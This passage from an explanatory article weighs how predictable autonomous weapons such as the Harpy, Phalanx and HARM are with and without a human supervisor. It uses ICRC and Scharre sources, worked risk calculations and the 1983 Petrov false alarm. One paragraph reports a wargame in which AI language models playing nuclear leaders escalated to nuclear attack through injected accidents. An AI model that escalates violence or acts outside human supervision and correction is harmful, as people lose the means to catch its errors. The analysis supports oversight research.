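# Predictability of Autonomous Weapons With and Without Human Supervision

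## What it means for a weapon to be predictable

The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a cross between a missile and a drone, designed to destroy radars. A crew launches it towards an area where they expect to find enemy air defences. It circles there until its sensor detects a radio signal that matches a stored pattern, then dives on the source and explodes. At launch, the crew knows what kind of object the weapon will attack, but not which radar it will be, where or when the attack will happen, or who will be nearby.

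The Harpy is an autonomous weapon because, once a person has activated it (switched it on or launched it), it selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations since at least 2014, and much of the argument concerns predictability, meaning how well users can foresee what a weapon will attack, when, where and with what effect. One camp wants a person to supervise every such weapon. Another would let commanders delegate attacks to the machine within limits they set beforehand, and a third would ban any weapon whose effects its users cannot predict. The disagreement is partly about words, because "predictable" can refer to several properties, and a weapon can have some of them without the others.

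### Autonomy and human control

Commanders begin with a target category, a class of people or objects they are willing to attack, such as enemy air-defence radars. A weapon cannot act on a verbal description, so engineers turn the category into a target profile, which is a pattern in sensor data such as a radio frequency, an infrared outline or a range of speeds. After activation, the sensor measures its surroundings, software compares the measurements with the profile, and a match triggers an attack. None of this requires artificial intelligence. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) that existing autonomous weapons mostly run on simple fixed rules. An air-defence system, for example, fires if an incoming object moves within a certain range of speeds and along a certain path.

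The profile only approximates the category of targets it stands for, so a weapon that is working properly can still strike objects outside that category. In his 2021 speech *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, then ICRC president Peter Maurer imagined a weapon whose profile for troop transports also fits civilian buses, causing it to strike every bus over a wide area.

Government experts are negotiating a definition of autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW expert group's *Rolling Text* (2025) describes a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if a person set the parameters of its targets. The Harpy would therefore count, even though people chose the radar signals it looks for. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*, an analysis from the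 law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy, identifies selection as the core of the definition. Selection distinguishes an autonomous weapon from software that only informs a person's choice of target, and from a missile that flies to a target somebody has already chosen.

People's role after activation varies widely, and weapons are usually classified by that role, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is. A semi-autonomous weapon, which specialists call "human in the loop", attacks only targets, or a specific target group, that an operator has selected. The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) includes fire-and-forget missiles in this class because they steer themselves to a target that a person has identified. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Paul Scharre's 2016 study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, contrasts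 the HARM, a missile that homes in on a radar's emissions, with the Harpy. Both weapons hunt radars, but a person picks the specific radar only for the HARM.

A supervised autonomous weapon ("human on the loop") attacks by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. The systems that protect warships from incoming missiles work this way. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, told AFP in *Robots tueurs* (2026) that the crew supervises such a system but does not approve each shot, because the missile arrives too fast. Under full delegation ("human out of the loop"), no operator can watch or stop the weapon after activation. The standard example is the Harpy operating on its own over enemy territory.

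Terms such as "supervised" and "full delegation" describe how a weapon is used, and one weapon may move between these modes. Many air-defence systems and some loitering munitions have an autonomous mode that the crew can switch on for a limited period. The ICRC also describes border sentry guns that pick out people automatically but wait for a person to authorise fire; manufacturers have offered versions that fire without authorisation. A change in the operator's attention is also enough to change the mode. Scharre's example is a thermostat, which runs unsupervised while its owner is out, unless the owner is watching it on a phone and can change the setting. By the same logic, a supervised weapon becomes fully delegated when the sailor supervising it walks away from the console, even though its software has not changed.

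Most autonomous weapons still operate under human supervision. A Stockholm International Peace Research Institute survey cited by the ICRC found 49 existing weapons that could select and attack targets by themselves, and in 2019 nearly all such weapons had an operator watching in real time.

### Four properties under one word

Reliability is how often a weapon performs its task correctly under stated conditions. Predictability of behaviour, which the ICRC calls "narrow", is knowing how the machine will respond to a given input. Predictability of outcome, which the ICRC calls "broad", is knowing what will happen when somebody activates the weapon at a particular place and time. The ICRC's usual example of the difference is the anti-personnel mine. Understanding is being able to say why the machine acted as it did.

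A good landmine reliably explodes when something heavy enough presses on it. Its behaviour is about as predictable as a machine's can be, and anyone can understand why it exploded. But the soldier who buries it does not know when someone will step on it, or whether the victim will be an enemy soldier or a farmer's child. Better engineering would not remove this uncertainty, because it comes from the people who walk past. Mines had indiscriminate effects in most of the places where armies used them, and in 1997 states agreed a treaty that prohibits anti-personnel mines.

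Radar-hunting munitions have the same problem in a milder form. They can be reliable on average while the next attack remains unpredictable in the respects that matter most. If such a weapon found and hit a matching radar in 95 out of 100 launches, a staff officer could use that figure to work out how many to buy. The crew of a single launch could learn very little from it about the attack they were about to start, because all 95 successes count the same whether the radar stood on an empty hill or on a site that civilians also use, a risk that Gisel raises.

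Not knowing which target a weapon will strike matters more when the possible targets differ more from one another. The crew of a warship under attack does not know which incoming missile its guns will engage first, and does not need to know, because every possible target is a missile and the nearest civilian may be many miles away. In a busy harbour, the same guns might hit a wider range of things, including civilians. Predictability of outcome therefore depends on the setting as well as the weapon's design. The ICRC notes that engineers find it much easier to make an aircraft's autopilot predictable than a self-driving car, largely because there are fewer obstacles in the sky.

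*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study of predictability in military AI from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), makes a slightly different distinction, between technical and operational predictability. A system is technically predictable if it performs a task in use as well as it did in testing or on its training data. It is operationally predictable to the extent that people can anticipate its individual actions in a given operation. Technical predictability is close to reliability, but also requires that performance carry over from testing to the field. Operational predictability is closer to the ICRC's broad sense of predictability, and a weapon that roams in search of targets will always fall short of it, however well it performs in tests.

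Understanding becomes a separate problem with software that learns. A neural network draws its working rules from large numbers of examples, and often even its designers cannot trace why it classified an image as it did. Scharre describes an experiment on networks that generally identified objects about as well as people do. Shown pictures that looked to people like static or wavy lines, the networks labelled them as animals and other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. Soldiers can imagine a comrade mistaking a bus for a troop carrier and guard against it, but nobody would have thought to guard against the networks' mistake. The ICRC compares systems that learn by trial and error to a drop of water falling on a mountain of unknown shape, which will surely reach the lake below, but by an unknown route. The outcome is foreseeable and the process obscure, which is the reverse of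 a mine.

A weapon can be autonomous without being opaque, as the mine is, and opaque software does not always control a weapon. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) treats an opaque program in control of a weapon as the dangerous case. If the program only advises, a person has a chance to notice an odd answer, but if a weapon fires on that answer, the result may be a mistaken attack that nobody could have foreseen. The ICRC currently calls an autonomous weapon "unpredictable" when the user cannot understand, predict and explain how it functions and what it does. That may be a sensible test for a treaty, but it is a poor guide to what has gone wrong in a given case, because it combines several properties and a weapon may fail on only one of them.

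### Knowing where a system will fail

A complex system may behave predictably and safely under most conditions, but its users cannot be confident that it will do so under all conditions, so they cannot tell where it will begin to fail. Scharre calls it a common misunderstanding that complex weapons are simply unpredictable. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022), a survey of expert terminology, distinguishes predictability from reliability because a failure can itself be predictable.

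Two hypothetical weapons are equally reliable, each picking the right object in 98 out of 100 trials. The first errs at random, with a 2 per cent chance of a mistake on every attack. The second errs only in heavy rain, which fell during two of the trials, but then it errs every time. A commander who knows about the rain problem will prefer the second weapon and avoid using it in heavy rain. Without that knowledge, the commander may send out fifty in a downpour, and all fifty will attack the wrong object. Fifty of the first weapon would make one mistake on average, with about a 64 per cent chance of at least one.

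Even expensive weapons can fail unpredictably under conditions that their developers know about. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight American F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems as they crossed the international date line. Everyone involved knew about the date line, but the tests had not revealed what the software would do there.

The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that adding AI, above all AI that may respond differently to the same input, increases unpredictability "exponentially". The paper is a two-page appeal to governments and offers no measurements, so the word is best read as emphasis. The underlying worry is still sound, and Scharre shares it. As a system and its surroundings become more complex, it becomes harder to identify the conditions in which the system will fail before it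 encounters them.

In his account, operators keep an autonomous system under control by predicting what it will do in the setting where they use it, including when it will fail, and by being able to correct it when it does something else. The ability to correct the system can partly make up for gaps in prediction, but under full delegation operators have only their predictions to rely on. A supervisor may be able to limit a weapon's damage potential, which is the harm it could do while failing before someone corrects it or it runs out of ammunition, but does not make its behaviour any more regular.

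### Why the law of war needs foreseeable effects

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, places three basic duties on anyone who attacks. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as verifying the target. All three duties require a judgement about the future, and the relevant facts can change quickly. A civilian lorry that an army borrows to carry troops is a lawful target while it carries them, but normally stops being one when the army returns it. A soldier can gain protection within seconds by surrendering or being wounded. Attackers cannot make these judgements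 unless they know roughly what a weapon will hit and in what surroundings.

A rifleman judges a target and fires at almost the same moment, whereas an autonomous weapon may strike long after anyone last judged whether it should. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) concludes that the user must make this judgement at activation. The judgement must cover every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and for as long as it stays active, and allow for changes the user could reasonably foresee. On this view, a commander who activates a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could well trigger it is making an indiscriminate attack, and one who cannot anticipate the effects at all is firing blind. The user need not know which missile or radar the weapon will hit, as long as all the likely targets are lawful. This standard depends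 on the ICRC's position that an attack begins at activation, and the ICRC acknowledges that others disagree about when an attack begins and what it includes. If the attack begins only when the weapon finds its target, a supervisor who is still watching could make the legal judgement then. With full delegation this disagreement hardly matters, because no one can make the judgement after activation.

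## The case for human supervision

Supporters of human supervision base their argument on what happens after a weapon makes a mistake. Someone who approves each attack, or who watches the weapon and can stop it, limits how often it can repeat the error. A commander can't predict whether or where the weapon will fail, but can estimate in advance how many wrong attacks it could make before a person intervened, perhaps one or two. Without supervision, it could repeat the error until it had used all its munitions.

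Scharre bases this argument on safety alone, leaving law and ethics aside. He assumes that the weapon does its job lawfully under most conditions. This makes the argument harder to dismiss, because it applies even to weapons that usually work as intended.

### Correcting what nobody predicted

Scharre's two means of control, prediction and correction, deal with different failures. Through prediction, users keep a weapon out of conditions in which they know it will fail. Correction is for the failures that nobody foresaw, and he expects some of those in any complex system, however careful its makers. He similarly splits risk into the probability of a failure and its consequence. Testing and training mainly reduce the probability, while a supervisor mainly reduces the consequence.

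Scharre's main military example comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when crews of the Patriot, an American air-defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft. Having people in the loop did not prevent either error, but in Scharre's reading, they saw that the system was malfunctioning and halted it. He thinks a Patriot that nobody could observe or stop might have destroyed far more aircraft. This claim cannot be tested, and the correction was imperfect, since the second aircraft was shot down nine days after the first.

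Scharre compares the supervisor to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices drop too quickly. A circuit breaker does not prevent the first bad trade, but it gives people time to think before the next one. The American C-RAM, a gun system that defends bases against rockets and mortar rounds, already works roughly like this. Its radars find and track an incoming round, and its software marks out a no-fire sector around each friendly aircraft more precisely than a person could. Before each engagement, an operator must confirm that the target is a rocket or mortar round, check that no friendly aircraft is in the way, and press a button.

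Scharre argues that human supervision will still have a purpose as machines improve, because a person can do several jobs in an attack and better machines take over only some of them. Some weapons need an operator to hit anything. An operator may also judge whether a target is worth the harm to people nearby, or act as a fail-safe who stops the weapon when it fails or when the situation changes. A satellite-guided bomb needs no help with steering, but a crew that could see the target area and call the bomb off would still be doing the other two jobs. Even very high accuracy in ordinary conditions is not evidence of what a weapon will do in conditions outside its programming.

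The ICRC lists three requirements for supervision in this sense: the operator must understand the situation, have enough time to intervene, and have a means of doing so, such as a radio link or a physical switch. Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 2)*, a legal essay on autonomous weapons, separates monitoring a weapon from controlling it and points out that in combat neither is an effective check without the other. Scharre gives the example of a self-driving car in dense motorway traffic whose inattentive driver could in theory grab the wheel. He calls this the illusion of control, though the same wheel might be useful to an attentive driver at low speed. The ICRC treats live supervision, with the power to switch the weapon off, as an absolute minimum for countering uncertainty about what an autonomous weapon will attack, but adds that even this is not a complete solution.

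### How much damage a failure can do

Scharre breaks damage potential into factors that a planner could estimate. The first is the hazard of the task itself. A weapon that drops 2,000-pound bombs is more dangerous than one armed with a taser, and one that targets people puts civilians at greater risk than one that targets tanks or radars. The second is the surroundings, just as a car is more dangerous on a crowded street than on a closed track. The third is the time between the start of a failure and the moment somebody corrects it. The remaining factors are the rate of fire, the ammunition on board and how far the weapon can travel. A weapon that has stopped responding to commands can also cause trouble without firing, because friendly troops would have to keep clear of it as they would of a minefield.

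He compares four weapons that attack radars to show what difference a supervisor makes. Two of them, the HARM missile and the Harpy, exist. The other two are hypothetical drones that could use the same kind of sensor.

| Weapon | Who picks the radar | Time available to find a wrong target | Wrong targets it could hit | What operators can do after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | The operator, before launch | About 4.5 minutes of flight | One | Fire no more |
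| Harpy | The weapon | More than 2.5 hours | One | Launch no more, though they may be unable to recall those in the air |
| Semi-autonomous drone | The operator, by radio, for each attack | Short, once the operator has approved a missile launch | One for each mistaken approval | Refuse further approvals |
| Fully autonomous drone | The weapon | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles | Nothing until the mission ends |

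Suppose all four have the same flaw and mistake some friendly or civilian transmitters for enemy radars. A HARM can make this mistake only if such a transmitter lies within its narrow field of view during a few minutes of flight. The Harpy has more than thirty times as long to come across one, over a much wider area, so a wrong strike is more likely, even though its warhead does no more damage than the HARM's. The fully autonomous drone can search as freely as the Harpy and can also attack again.

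The HARM and the Harpy differ in range and endurance as well as in who chooses the target, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the operator. Comparing the two drones does, because they could be the same aircraft, with the same missiles and the same flaw, patrolling the same area for the same length of time. Only one sends its operator a description of each target, perhaps with a picture of the surroundings, and waits for approval before attacking. Scharre puts the supervised drone's damage potential close to that of the HARM, although it can search as widely as a Harpy. Nearly all of the difference in damage potential between the two drones comes from requiring the operator's approval.

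The pause also changes what the operator knows when deciding. A person approving a strike on one radar can consider whether it stands in a town and who lives next to it, while a crew launching a Harpy can only consider whether attacking radars somewhere in the area would be acceptable in general.

### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are invented, but they show how the factors combine. A weapon carries 12 munitions and has a fault that makes every target it proposes a wrong one. An operator must approve each attack, recognises a wrong target 80 per cent of the time, and shuts the weapon down on recognising one. The first wrong attack goes ahead with a probability of 0.2. A second happens only if the operator misses the error twice running, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, and so on up to the twelfth. The expected number of wrong attacks is the sum of these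 probabilities:

0.2 + 0.2² + 0.2³ + … + 0.2¹² ≈ 0.25

Without an operator, the weapon makes all 12 wrong attacks. An operator who catches only 20 per cent of the errors lets the first attack through with a probability of 0.8, but the expected total falls to about 3.7. Even this operator prevents more than two thirds of the wrong attacks on average, because catching one error stops all the attacks that would have followed.

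That result depends on the operator shutting the weapon down. If the operator refused one target but left the weapon running, the munition would stay on board and the weapon would propose another target, so all 12 would eventually get past the operator.

The argument also depends on the operator having an independent chance of noticing the fault at each attack. If a misleading picture on the screen fools the operator once, the next may do so again for the same reason. In the extreme case, where the operator either spots the fault at the first attack or never does, the expected number of wrong attacks rises from 0.25 to 2.4 for the better operator (0.2 × 12) and from 3.7 to 9.6 for the worse one (0.8 × 12). Both figures are still below 12, but the better operator now has a one-in-five chance of approving all 12 attacks, compared with about four in a billion if the chances are independent.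 The argument therefore depends heavily on how often real supervisors miss errors and whether they miss the same ones repeatedly.

An operator who only watches has a different difficulty, because the weapon keeps attacking unless the operator intervenes. Suppose this operator needs 60 seconds from the first wrong attack to realise what is happening and stop the weapon. If it attacks every 20 seconds, it makes three wrong attacks in that time, at 0, 20 and 40 seconds. If it attacks every 2 seconds, it fires its twelfth and last munition after 22 seconds, long before the operator can stop it. The operator would have to stop it in less than 22 seconds to save even one target. Scharre accepts that a nominally supervised system may have a high damage potential in practice if it acts much faster than people can.

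A commander could also have held the faster weapon to three wrong attacks without supervision, by loading only three munitions. Supporters of supervision therefore have to show that it does something that limits set beforehand cannot. Part of their answer is that a fixed limit restricts right and wrong attacks equally. A weapon loaded with three munitions could use at most three against real targets, whereas an operator can let a weapon that is working properly use all 12.

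### When many weapons share a flaw

Armies load identical software onto large numbers of weapons, so if one weapon mistakes a certain civilian transmitter for a radar, the others of that model probably will too. Scharre therefore wants planners to add up the damage potential of all the weapons of one type in operation at the same time. Fifty unsupervised copies of the faulty weapon in the example would make 600 wrong attacks. With fifty operators who each catch 80 per cent of errors independently, the expected total is about 12 or 13. The total could be lower still, because the first operator to notice the fault can warn the others.

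People also fail, but they tend to fail in different ways from one another. One soldier's mistake can kill many people, yet Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers across a front would make exactly the same mistake. An enemy who found a flaw in an autonomous weapon's software could exploit it in every copy. Tricking all the human operators would be harder, because they can ignore an order that makes no sense, such as a radio message telling them to attack their own side, or notice that target coordinates match their own base.

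This is a good reason to have many supervisors, but a weaker reason to put one supervisor in charge of many weapons. Even separate supervisors share training, orders and intelligence reports, and those who supervise the same model look at the same display. If one person oversaw all fifty weapons through a display that reproduced the weapons' error, the one-in-five lapse from the earlier example could let through all 600 attacks. An army that adopts autonomous weapons to save on personnel will be tempted to do this, and would lose much of the protection that Scharre attributes to human variety.

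### What full delegation leaves uncertain

Removing the supervisor also leaves people knowing less about an attack before, during and after it, and a count of wrong attacks does not capture this loss.

Before an attack, the uncertainty is about which target the weapon will strike. Requiring approval means the semi-autonomous drone cannot attack a radar until a person knows which one it is, although at launch its crew can predict no better than a Harpy crew which radar it will find. An operator who only watches has a weaker version of this protection, and at a high rate of fire may not learn what the target was until the weapon has hit it.

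During a mission, a human supervisor can check whether the orders still fit the circumstances. On 17 April 1999, in NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, two American F-15Es set out to attack a mobile radar in Serbia. They carried a weapon that an officer on board steers using video from a camera in its nose. Scharre quotes an account of what followed. The weapon flew towards coordinates that headquarters had supplied, but the crew could not find the radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The tape later showed the outline of an Orthodox church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar.

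A munition that flew to the coordinates by itself would have hit the church without malfunctioning. A Harpy might have done better, because it attacks radar signals, which a church does not normally emit. But users could not have learned from its sensor that a real radar was parked beside the church. Orders can also go out of date through no error by the people who gave them, as when troops surrender, refugees move into a valley, or governments agree a ceasefire. Scherer notes that commanders cannot give new orders to a weapon that has no mechanism for human control. Such a weapon acts on its last instructions, which could be a day old for a drone that stays up for 24 hours.

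After a strike on the wrong object, people have to work out whether the weapon malfunctioned, correctly carried out a bad order, or did what somebody intended. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes a hypothetical bad order. Commanders tell a system to reduce the enemy's presence by minimising the sound of gunfire, and it starts attacking anything loud, including building sites and celebratory fireworks. Investigators could not tell from the deaths at a firework display alone whether the cause was this order, a broken acoustic sensor, or an officer who wanted to terrorise the town.

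Knowing which state's autonomous weapon carried out a strike does not establish who deployed it or who commanded the deployment. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) treats these as three separate questions in its framework for cyber operations that an AI system starts by itself, and the same distinction applies to drones. Wreckage can reveal a drone's manufacturer and perhaps its owner, but the owner holds most of the evidence of what the commanders intended. If a person had to approve the strike, investigators can at least ask what that person saw and believed. With full delegation, nobody approves the individual strike, so investigators have to work back from the software and the original orders.

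This last uncertainty is the most likely to turn an accident into a war. Scharre points out that a Harpy cannot return after launch, so launching one is already a decision to attack. A drone can return, so a government might send one to patrol a disputed border during a crisis without intending to attack. If the drone is armed and fully autonomous, the government has delegated to it the choice of targets and possibly the decision to start fighting. Suppose it destroys a radar across the border. The drone has not malfunctioned, since the radar matches its target profile and would be a lawful target in wartime, but no one in the government wanted to attack the radar that day.

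If an autonomous drone destroys another country's air-defence radar by accident, that country may take the strike for the start of a planned air offensive. The drone's owner can say it was an accident, but a government that had planned the offensive would say the same. If the victim expects more strikes, it could lose the rest of its defences while waiting for an investigation. If it retaliates, the drone's owner, knowing the first strike was unintended, sees a deliberate attack. Meanwhile, other drones with the same software may still be in the air. With working supervision, their operators could at least ground them. The other side can observe this, and the owner gives up the use of the drones, so grounding them is more convincing than an apology. Supervision can also make an accident harder to excuse, because a government that has promised that a person approves every attack will struggle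 to persuade anyone that the machine was at fault.

The evidence on unintended escalation comes from wargames. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research institute RAND, describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals of de-escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to show resolve. An opponent who has just seen a government loosen restrictions on its weapons as a threat has less reason to believe that the next strike was a mistake.

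In a newer simulation, players could not tell when an opponent had escalated by accident. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three AI language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Once a player reached the nuclear options, each move carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk that the simulation would replace it with a more escalatory one, and only the player who had moved would know. GPT-5.2 twice carried out an all-out nuclear attack in this way, after choosing a final warning in one game and a more limited nuclear campaign in the other. Its opponent saw the attack but not the less extreme action it had chosen. Payne set the accident rate himself and tested no weapons, so the games are not evidence of how often such accidents would happen or how human leaders would interpret them.

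*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists accidents, machine speed and the bypassing of human "firebreaks" among the ways AI could destabilise relations between nuclear powers. It nevertheless concludes that the effect will depend fundamentally on second-strike capability, a country's ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A government that trusts its forces to survive has less to fear from waiting, so it can investigate an apparent attack before responding.

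### Stanislav Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

The best-known case of a person rejecting a machine's output occurred early on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites, when the system reported the launch of an American nuclear missile and then of four more. Unal and Cournoyer (2022), in *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making*, reconstruct the night for the London think tank Chatham House, mainly from interviews that Petrov gave later. Petrov checked the data from other satellites, which agreed with the alarm. Bad weather ruled out visual confirmation. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability grade, which made him suspicious because he doubted that the system could reach that grade in that night's conditions. No radar had confirmed the launches,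 and he thought that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with five missiles from a single base. He correctly reported a false alarm. The satellites had detected reflected sunlight.

Scharre argues that an autonomous system in Petrov's place would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do. Petrov considered factors that the warning software did not, such as the purpose of an American first strike. He also knew the machine well, having spent several weeks debugging its main computer. Programmers could have added a rule about the number of missiles, as Chatham House acknowledges, but they could not have thought of every such rule in advance. The case shows that a supervisor can catch an error that the machine rates as certain, by considering factors that its designers left out.

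The Petrov incident does not show that he prevented a nuclear war. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) describes Soviet retaliation as almost certain had he passed on the warning. The PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical account from a Russian research institute, argues that the duty officer had no say over launching missiles, that his superiors would have checked the warning against other sources before it reached the people who did, and that the satellite system was still on trial and not yet part of the chain of command. The PIR Center is not impartial, since it dismisses the Western coverage as propaganda, but Chatham House largely supports its account of the procedure. The Soviet Union probably planned to launch only once it was under attack, not on a warning alone, and the alarm may have gone to the general staff automatically whatever Petrov did.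 Some details rest on his memory, and he gave differing accounts of what his colleagues at the monitors told him and whether he could use it.

One success does not show how often supervisors succeed. Petrov told the BBC that he was never sure the warning was false and had put the odds at 50-50. He believed that his colleagues, who were professional soldiers without his civilian education, would have raised the alarm, and he was on duty only because one of them was ill. A 2014 Chatham House study found that human judgement had frequently averted nuclear incidents, but a collection of near misses does not establish a success rate either. Less than four weeks before Petrov's shift, Soviet air defences tracked a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, and people made every decision. The fighter pilot following it reported flashing lights, but this did not alarm the controllers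 on the ground. He was ordered to fire, and all 269 people on board the airliner died.

Petrov's reasoning could also have led him to dismiss a real attack, since a supervisor who rejects warnings of small attacks will reject the true ones too. In 1995 Russian commanders took a single Norwegian research rocket seriously enough to bring President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase from which he could order a nuclear launch. One missile made no sense as a full first strike, but Scharre explains that it could have been meant to blind Russia's satellites before the main attack.

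Finally, Petrov was supervising a warning system, not a weapon. The system at Serpukhov-15 could only sound an alarm, and Chatham House estimates that he had 8 to 15 minutes for checks. He told the BBC that when the siren went off, he stared at the screen for several seconds, unable to move. His hesitation could not cause a missile launch. A weapon that needs approval for each attack would also have held its fire during those seconds, but one that fires unless somebody stops it would have kept firing.

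## The case for delegation within limits set beforehand

Supporters of delegation point out that a crew that must approve each attack still does not know at launch which radar its drone will find. They argue that predictability comes from decisions people make before activation: what the weapon may attack, where, for how long, how many times, in what surroundings and after what tests. These limits can keep the weapon from encountering objects it would mistake for targets, whereas a supervisor acts only after the weapon has proposed or made a wrong attack. The limits also work without a radio link or an alert operator.

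The careful version of this view does not justify letting weapons roam freely. A commander who cannot state a weapon's limits, or does not know how it errs within them, should not activate it.

### Limits a commander can set

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, sorts the means of control into three groups. People can restrict the weapon, control the environment in which they use it, or supervise it and intervene. The study recommends combining all three, and its test is whether the user is reasonably certain of the weapon's effects and can limit them as the law requires. Supporters of delegation rely on the first two and treat supervision as useful where it is possible.

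Two existing weapons, the Harpy and the Phalanx, show how the restrictions work. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects American warships from missiles.

The most basic restriction is on the type of target. The Phalanx in its automatic mode fires at objects that approach fast on a course that could hit the ship, and few civilian objects do that. The Harpy's stored radar patterns rule out a bus or a farmhouse. Both profiles describe things that military equipment does and civilians seldom do, so engineers could build them decades ago with simple rules, but neither profile includes information about people near the target.

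Limits on the area and duration of a weapon's operation determine how many wrong objects it could encounter. The Phalanx can hit things only within a mile or so of the ship, and its crew can turn automatic fire on when missiles threaten and off before entering harbour. A Harpy searches a much wider area for more than two and a half hours, during which the crew's knowledge of who is near the enemy's radars goes steadily out of date. A shorter flight would reduce the area searched and leave less time for that knowledge to become outdated.

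A limit on the number of attacks caps the damage if everything else fails. The Harpy has one warhead. The Phalanx has a magazine of about 1,550 rounds, which it can empty in roughly 20 seconds. Boulanin and colleagues also list limits on the weapon's effects and fail-safe mechanisms. A smaller warhead would limit the effects. Some fail-safes need no operator, such as a timer that steers a munition into empty ground if it has found no target after 30 minutes.

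Controlling the environment means using the weapon where there are no civilians, or keeping them out while it is active. This is much easier on the open sea, where a navy can warn ships away, than in a town, where some residents will not hear the warning and others will have nowhere to go. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), an essay by a former US Army Ranger, argues against letting machines decide whom to kill in close combat on the ground, but accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace.

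Setting these limits depends on testing. Staff need to know how often the weapon errs in conditions like those of the planned attack and which conditions to avoid, but experts disagree about how much can be learned from tests.

Strict limits of one kind do not always make up for the lack of another. The anti-personnel mine is among the most tightly limited weapons in area and number of attacks, but it has no time limit and nobody controls who walks past it.

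### The exposure calculation

A planner can estimate how many wrong attacks will occur within the limits by multiplying the number of non-targets the weapon will encounter by its false positive rate, the share of non-targets that it wrongly identifies as targets. Suppose a weapon with a false positive rate of 1 per cent searches 50 square kilometres for military vehicles, in a district with 2 civilian vehicles per square kilometre. It will encounter 100 civilian vehicles, so the expected number of wrong attacks is 100 × 0.01, or one.

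That is an average over many missions. A single mission has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one wrong attack, which is 1 minus the chance that the weapon classifies all 100 vehicles correctly (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the commander shrinks the area to 5 square kilometres and keeps the same software, the weapon encounters 10 civilian vehicles and the chance drops to about 10 per cent.

| Area searched | Civilian vehicles encountered | False positive rate | Expected wrong attacks | Chance of at least one |
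|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km² | 100 | 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 5 km² | 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 50 km² | 100 | 5% | 5 | 99% |
| 5 km² | 10 | 5% | 0.5 | 40% |

The calculation assumes that the weapon encounters each vehicle once and has enough munitions to attack everything it misidentifies. The first assumption fails when there is traffic, so the mission's duration matters as much as its area. If 50 new civilian vehicles drove into the larger area every hour, a six-hour mission would expose 400 vehicles to the weapon instead of 100, and at a 1 per cent misidentification rate the chance of a wrong attack would be 98 per cent.

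A weapon with one warhead, such as the Harpy, can make at most one wrong attack, but the chance of one may still be quite high. Suppose exactly one enemy vehicle is in the 50 square kilometres, and the weapon always recognises it and encounters all the vehicles in random order. The weapon has about a 37 per cent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle before it reaches the enemy vehicle. If the commander knows which 5 square kilometres the enemy vehicle is in, the chance is about 5 per cent.

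Two further assumptions are harder to defend. The first is that the false positive rate is known. The lower half of the table assumes that a weapon that erred 1 per cent of the time in tests errs 5 per cent of the time in the field. The small area, which looked fairly safe, then has a 40 per cent chance of a wrong attack. A commander who does not know the rate still benefits from the limit, because searching a tenth of the area cuts the expected number of wrong attacks by nine tenths whatever the rate is. But without knowing the rate, nobody can judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

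The other assumption is that errors are independent, so that misjudging one vehicle makes the weapon no more likely to misjudge the next. A weapon that fails only in certain conditions, like the earlier one that erred in heavy rain, violates this assumption. Suppose it works perfectly on 99 days out of 100 and on the hundredth takes every civilian vehicle for a military one. The false positive rate is still 1 per cent overall, and the expected number of wrong attacks per mission over 50 square kilometres is still one. But the wrong attacks all fall in one mission in 100, when the weapon attacks civilian vehicles until it runs out of munitions. Shrinking the area would reduce the harm done on that mission but would not make such a mission less likely. A supervisor who can shut the weapon down is most useful in this situation.

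Narrow limits also make the weapon less useful militarily. A commander who limits the search to 5 square kilometres must already know roughly where the enemy is. As the limits tighten, the weapon becomes more like a missile aimed at a target that somebody has already found, and there is less reason to let it choose its own.

### Consistency under stress

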